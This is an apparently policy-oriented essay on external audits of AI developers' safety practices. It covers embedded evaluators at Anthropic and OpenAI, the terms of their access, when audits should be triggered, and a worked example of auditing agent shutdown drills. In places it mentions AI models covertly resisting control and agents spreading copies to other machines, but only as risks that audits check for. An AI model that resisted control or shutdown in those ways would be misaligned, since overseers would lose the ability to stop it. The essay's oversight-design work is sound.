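A review could also be limited to whether a developer follows its own safety framework, as the Illinois audits will be. This is cheaper and leaves less room for argument, since the company has already written the criteria. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar review for the risk that models covertly work against their developers. The developer would state its safety claims, and outsiders would try to confirm or disprove them and report publicly.

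In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan wants developers to report regularly on how well their models follow their published specifications, which describe how the models should behave. He concedes that outsiders would find it hard to verify these reports. He also warns that developers who had to publish results might make their specifications vaguer or leave out behaviour that is hard to achieve.

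A developer that ignored an advisory and never mentioned it would pass all of these narrower reviews, because it would have made no claim to check. An auditor who also uses industry best practice as a standard would at least ask about the advisory.

INPO sends experienced staff from other utilities to evaluate nuclear plants. A similar industry body for AI could ask about every advisory on every visit. AI developers have some of the same incentives as utilities to support one. Brundage and colleagues cite Three Mile Island as an example of how one company's failure can set back a whole industry. But AI developers compete directly for customers and researchers, so they would be reluctant to show a rival's engineers how they train models. Some already worry that secrets could leak through an auditor they share with competitors. The body could employ its own inspectors instead, but it would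 lose some of the practical knowledge that engineers from other developers bring.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise the auditors of AI developers, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. The new body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might also run a public website listing each developer's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. If the website also listed advisories, readers could follow a developer's response much as they can follow the FAA's response to an NTSB recommendation.

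### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match the commitment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems.

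On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord calls for an external auditor and a board committee. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the phrase "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could apparently satisfy this by hiring an evaluator to test its models, even if nobody examined its safety practices.

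### What was in place by December 2026

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had started to give METR employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with near-employee access |
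| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Test models and try to defeat their safeguards | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Assess whether models covertly resist control and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
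| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, an AI research organisation | Review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Analyse models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

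METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

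OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo's staff may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though they can suggest others. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it on the grounds that it is unfavourable.

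Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz concludes that the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. The published terms support him, since ordinary employees do not need permission to talk to colleagues. Lowson and colleagues learned from interviews that nurses in English hospitals were not following alerts that their managers had signed off, so an auditor who can meet only approved staff may hear the managers' account instead.

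Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

By early December, the assessments had had little time to produce results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, so six weeks of work could not have ended before 25 December. Apollo's four months of work would last until at least mid-March 2027. OpenAI has said it plans further assessments, but none of its four assessors has a published date to return and check whether earlier findings still hold.

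The signatories' board committees have received much less attention than the evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, and the entry for their outside checks should be "no information".

### Checks by calendar, release or incident

Much can change at an AI developer between annual audits. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July 2026. If an auditor had visited in January 2026 and January 2027, at least these two releases would have come between the visits, and the version numbers suggest there were others. The break-in at Hugging Face and the publication of the federal practices would also have come between the visits.

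If releases are spread evenly over the year, the next annual audit begins an average of six months after a model's release. If that audit takes three months, its findings would come about nine months after the release, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

Checking at each release avoids this delay. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests, like the government's model tests, also reveal little about a company's procedures. A developer that released nothing would never be checked. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a company that may not prioritize outside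 customers.

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a much stronger form of checking tied to releases, in which a government regulator would authorise large training runs before they began and approve models before developers could sell them. The regulator could make shutdown drills a condition of approval, but the drills would then be a requirement, not an advisory.

Checks on fixed dates suit practices that continue whatever model a company is working on, though developers can prepare for a date they know. METR carried out this kind of check for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessing companies as a whole and planning to repeat the work periodically. The companies shared their most capable internal models and approved which confidential information METR could disclose.

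Outside investigations after an incident can show why a safeguard failed. METR examined the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and was investigating Anthropic's incidents by October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But someone has to notice an incident before it can be investigated, so developers with the weakest monitoring may face the fewest investigations.

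| Trigger | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Training, drills, staffing, decision-making | The developer can prepare, and much can change between visits |
| Model release | The abilities and safeguards of a particular model | Misses earlier internal use and developers that release nothing |
| Incident | The causes of a known failure | Depends on someone noticing the failure |

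Frequent light audits can sometimes match a thorough yearly one. In the earlier model, with lapse rate d and T years between audits, suppose that each audit finds only a share q of the lapses and the developer repairs those immediately. The long-run average is then

average adoption = [q / (1 − (1 − q)e^(−dT))] × (1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT)

With d = 0.2, a yearly audit that finds every lapse keeps average adoption at 91 percent, while four audits a year that each find half of the lapses keep it at 93 percent. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, four level 1 audits would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, and one level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more.

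However, the formula assumes that each light audit has an independent chance of finding each lapse. If auditors only read documents, and a team keeps its paperwork in order after it stops following the practice, the tenth audit will miss the lapse just as the first did.

For most safety advisories, a sensible schedule would be a first check about six months after publication, then one every year. Auditors should also return after a relevant incident or a major change to the teams or software involved. For advice about the model itself, such as which tests to run, checks at each release are also worth adding.

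### How an auditor could check shutdown drills

Suppose an advisory recommends that every team running AI agents practise shutting them all down every three months. This drill is invented, but the federal practices address similar topics.

The auditor would start by asking for records of each drill in the past year, with the date, the agents running at the time, the person who ordered the shutdown, how long it took and what went wrong. She would then compare these with the computer cluster's own logs. If a team reports that it stopped 400 agents at 10 a.m. on 3 March, the logs should show their processes ending at about that time. If a year of reports mentions no problems, she would have reason to look more closely.

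The auditor would then interview staff, preferably the engineer on duty at the weekend rather than the manager who wrote the policy. She could ask the engineer what happened in the last drill, what he would do if an agent began sending messages to another company, and whether he could stop a costly training run without permission. If he would first have to reach a vice-president at the weekend, the written policy is probably too optimistic.

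The auditor would then watch a drill at a time she chose. The developer could set aside a run that it could interrupt without much loss, and she could ask a team to stop every agent, including any copies the agents had started on other machines. She would time the shutdown and check the cluster's logs to confirm that nothing was still running. Brundage and colleagues put unannounced inspections at their highest level of assurance, but a developer could agree to one surprise drill without accepting everything else at that level.

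Six months later she would return, pick a different team to examine, and check whether the first had fixed its problems. She should return sooner if the developer replaced its shutdown software or merged the teams.

| Step | Evidence | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Drill reports that match computer logs | Whether staff could cope with an unplanned shutdown |
| Interview | A duty engineer who knows the steps and has the authority | Whether he would use it under pressure |
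| Observed drill | Every agent stops within the time limit | Whether other teams could do the same |
| Repeat visit | A second team passes and the first has fixed its problems | Whether the practice survives the next reorganisation |

The report should say which teams the auditor tested, when each began its drills and which requests the developer refused. Testing two teams would not be enough to conclude that the developer as a whole conducts shutdown drills.

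### Objections to outside checks

Audits are expensive, but large developers can afford them. A $1 million audit would take less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company that Illinois requires to have audits. Brundage and colleagues accept, however, that some small companies might abandon a product because they cannot manage even a light audit.

Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The non-profits and government institutes that specialise in testing frontier AI for safety probably employ only a few hundred people to do it full time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, since large banks have teams of resident examiners. He is right about an audit of the entire company, but checking a few advisories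 is a much smaller job, as the visits to English hospitals showed.

Developers also fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or help attackers. These risks are real, but auditors can reduce them by working on company premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic. The dispute is mainly about publication. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Secrecy is a weaker objection to checks on advisories, because an auditor can report that a team failed a shutdown drill without revealing how the company trains its models.

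The objection about independence is more serious, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire's tie is different, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. METR and other non-profits can use their own funds instead of taking payment from developers, but they still depend on developers for access. A levy on the industry, with an outside body assigning the auditors, would deal with both problems. Until then, published terms and the right to challenge redactions at least let readers see some of the pressure on an evaluator.

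Audits can also turn into box-ticking. If auditors count shutdown drills, a developer can hold four easy ones a year and learn nothing. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping an audit's goals stable while letting auditors change their methods and follow up unexpected problems. For shutdown drills, the goal would be that staff can stop every agent quickly, and the auditor could choose a harder situation each year.

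Outdated advice is a particular problem in AI, where standards that take years to revise may cover systems that change within months. An auditor who insisted on a second approval by a human might mark down a developer that had installed a better automatic block. Auditors should therefore accept alternatives that meet the same aim, as the NTSB does when it closes a recommendation, and record why the developer chose them. If several developers have replaced the recommended practice with something safer, auditors should tell the agency that issued the advisory so it can revise the text before the next round of visits.
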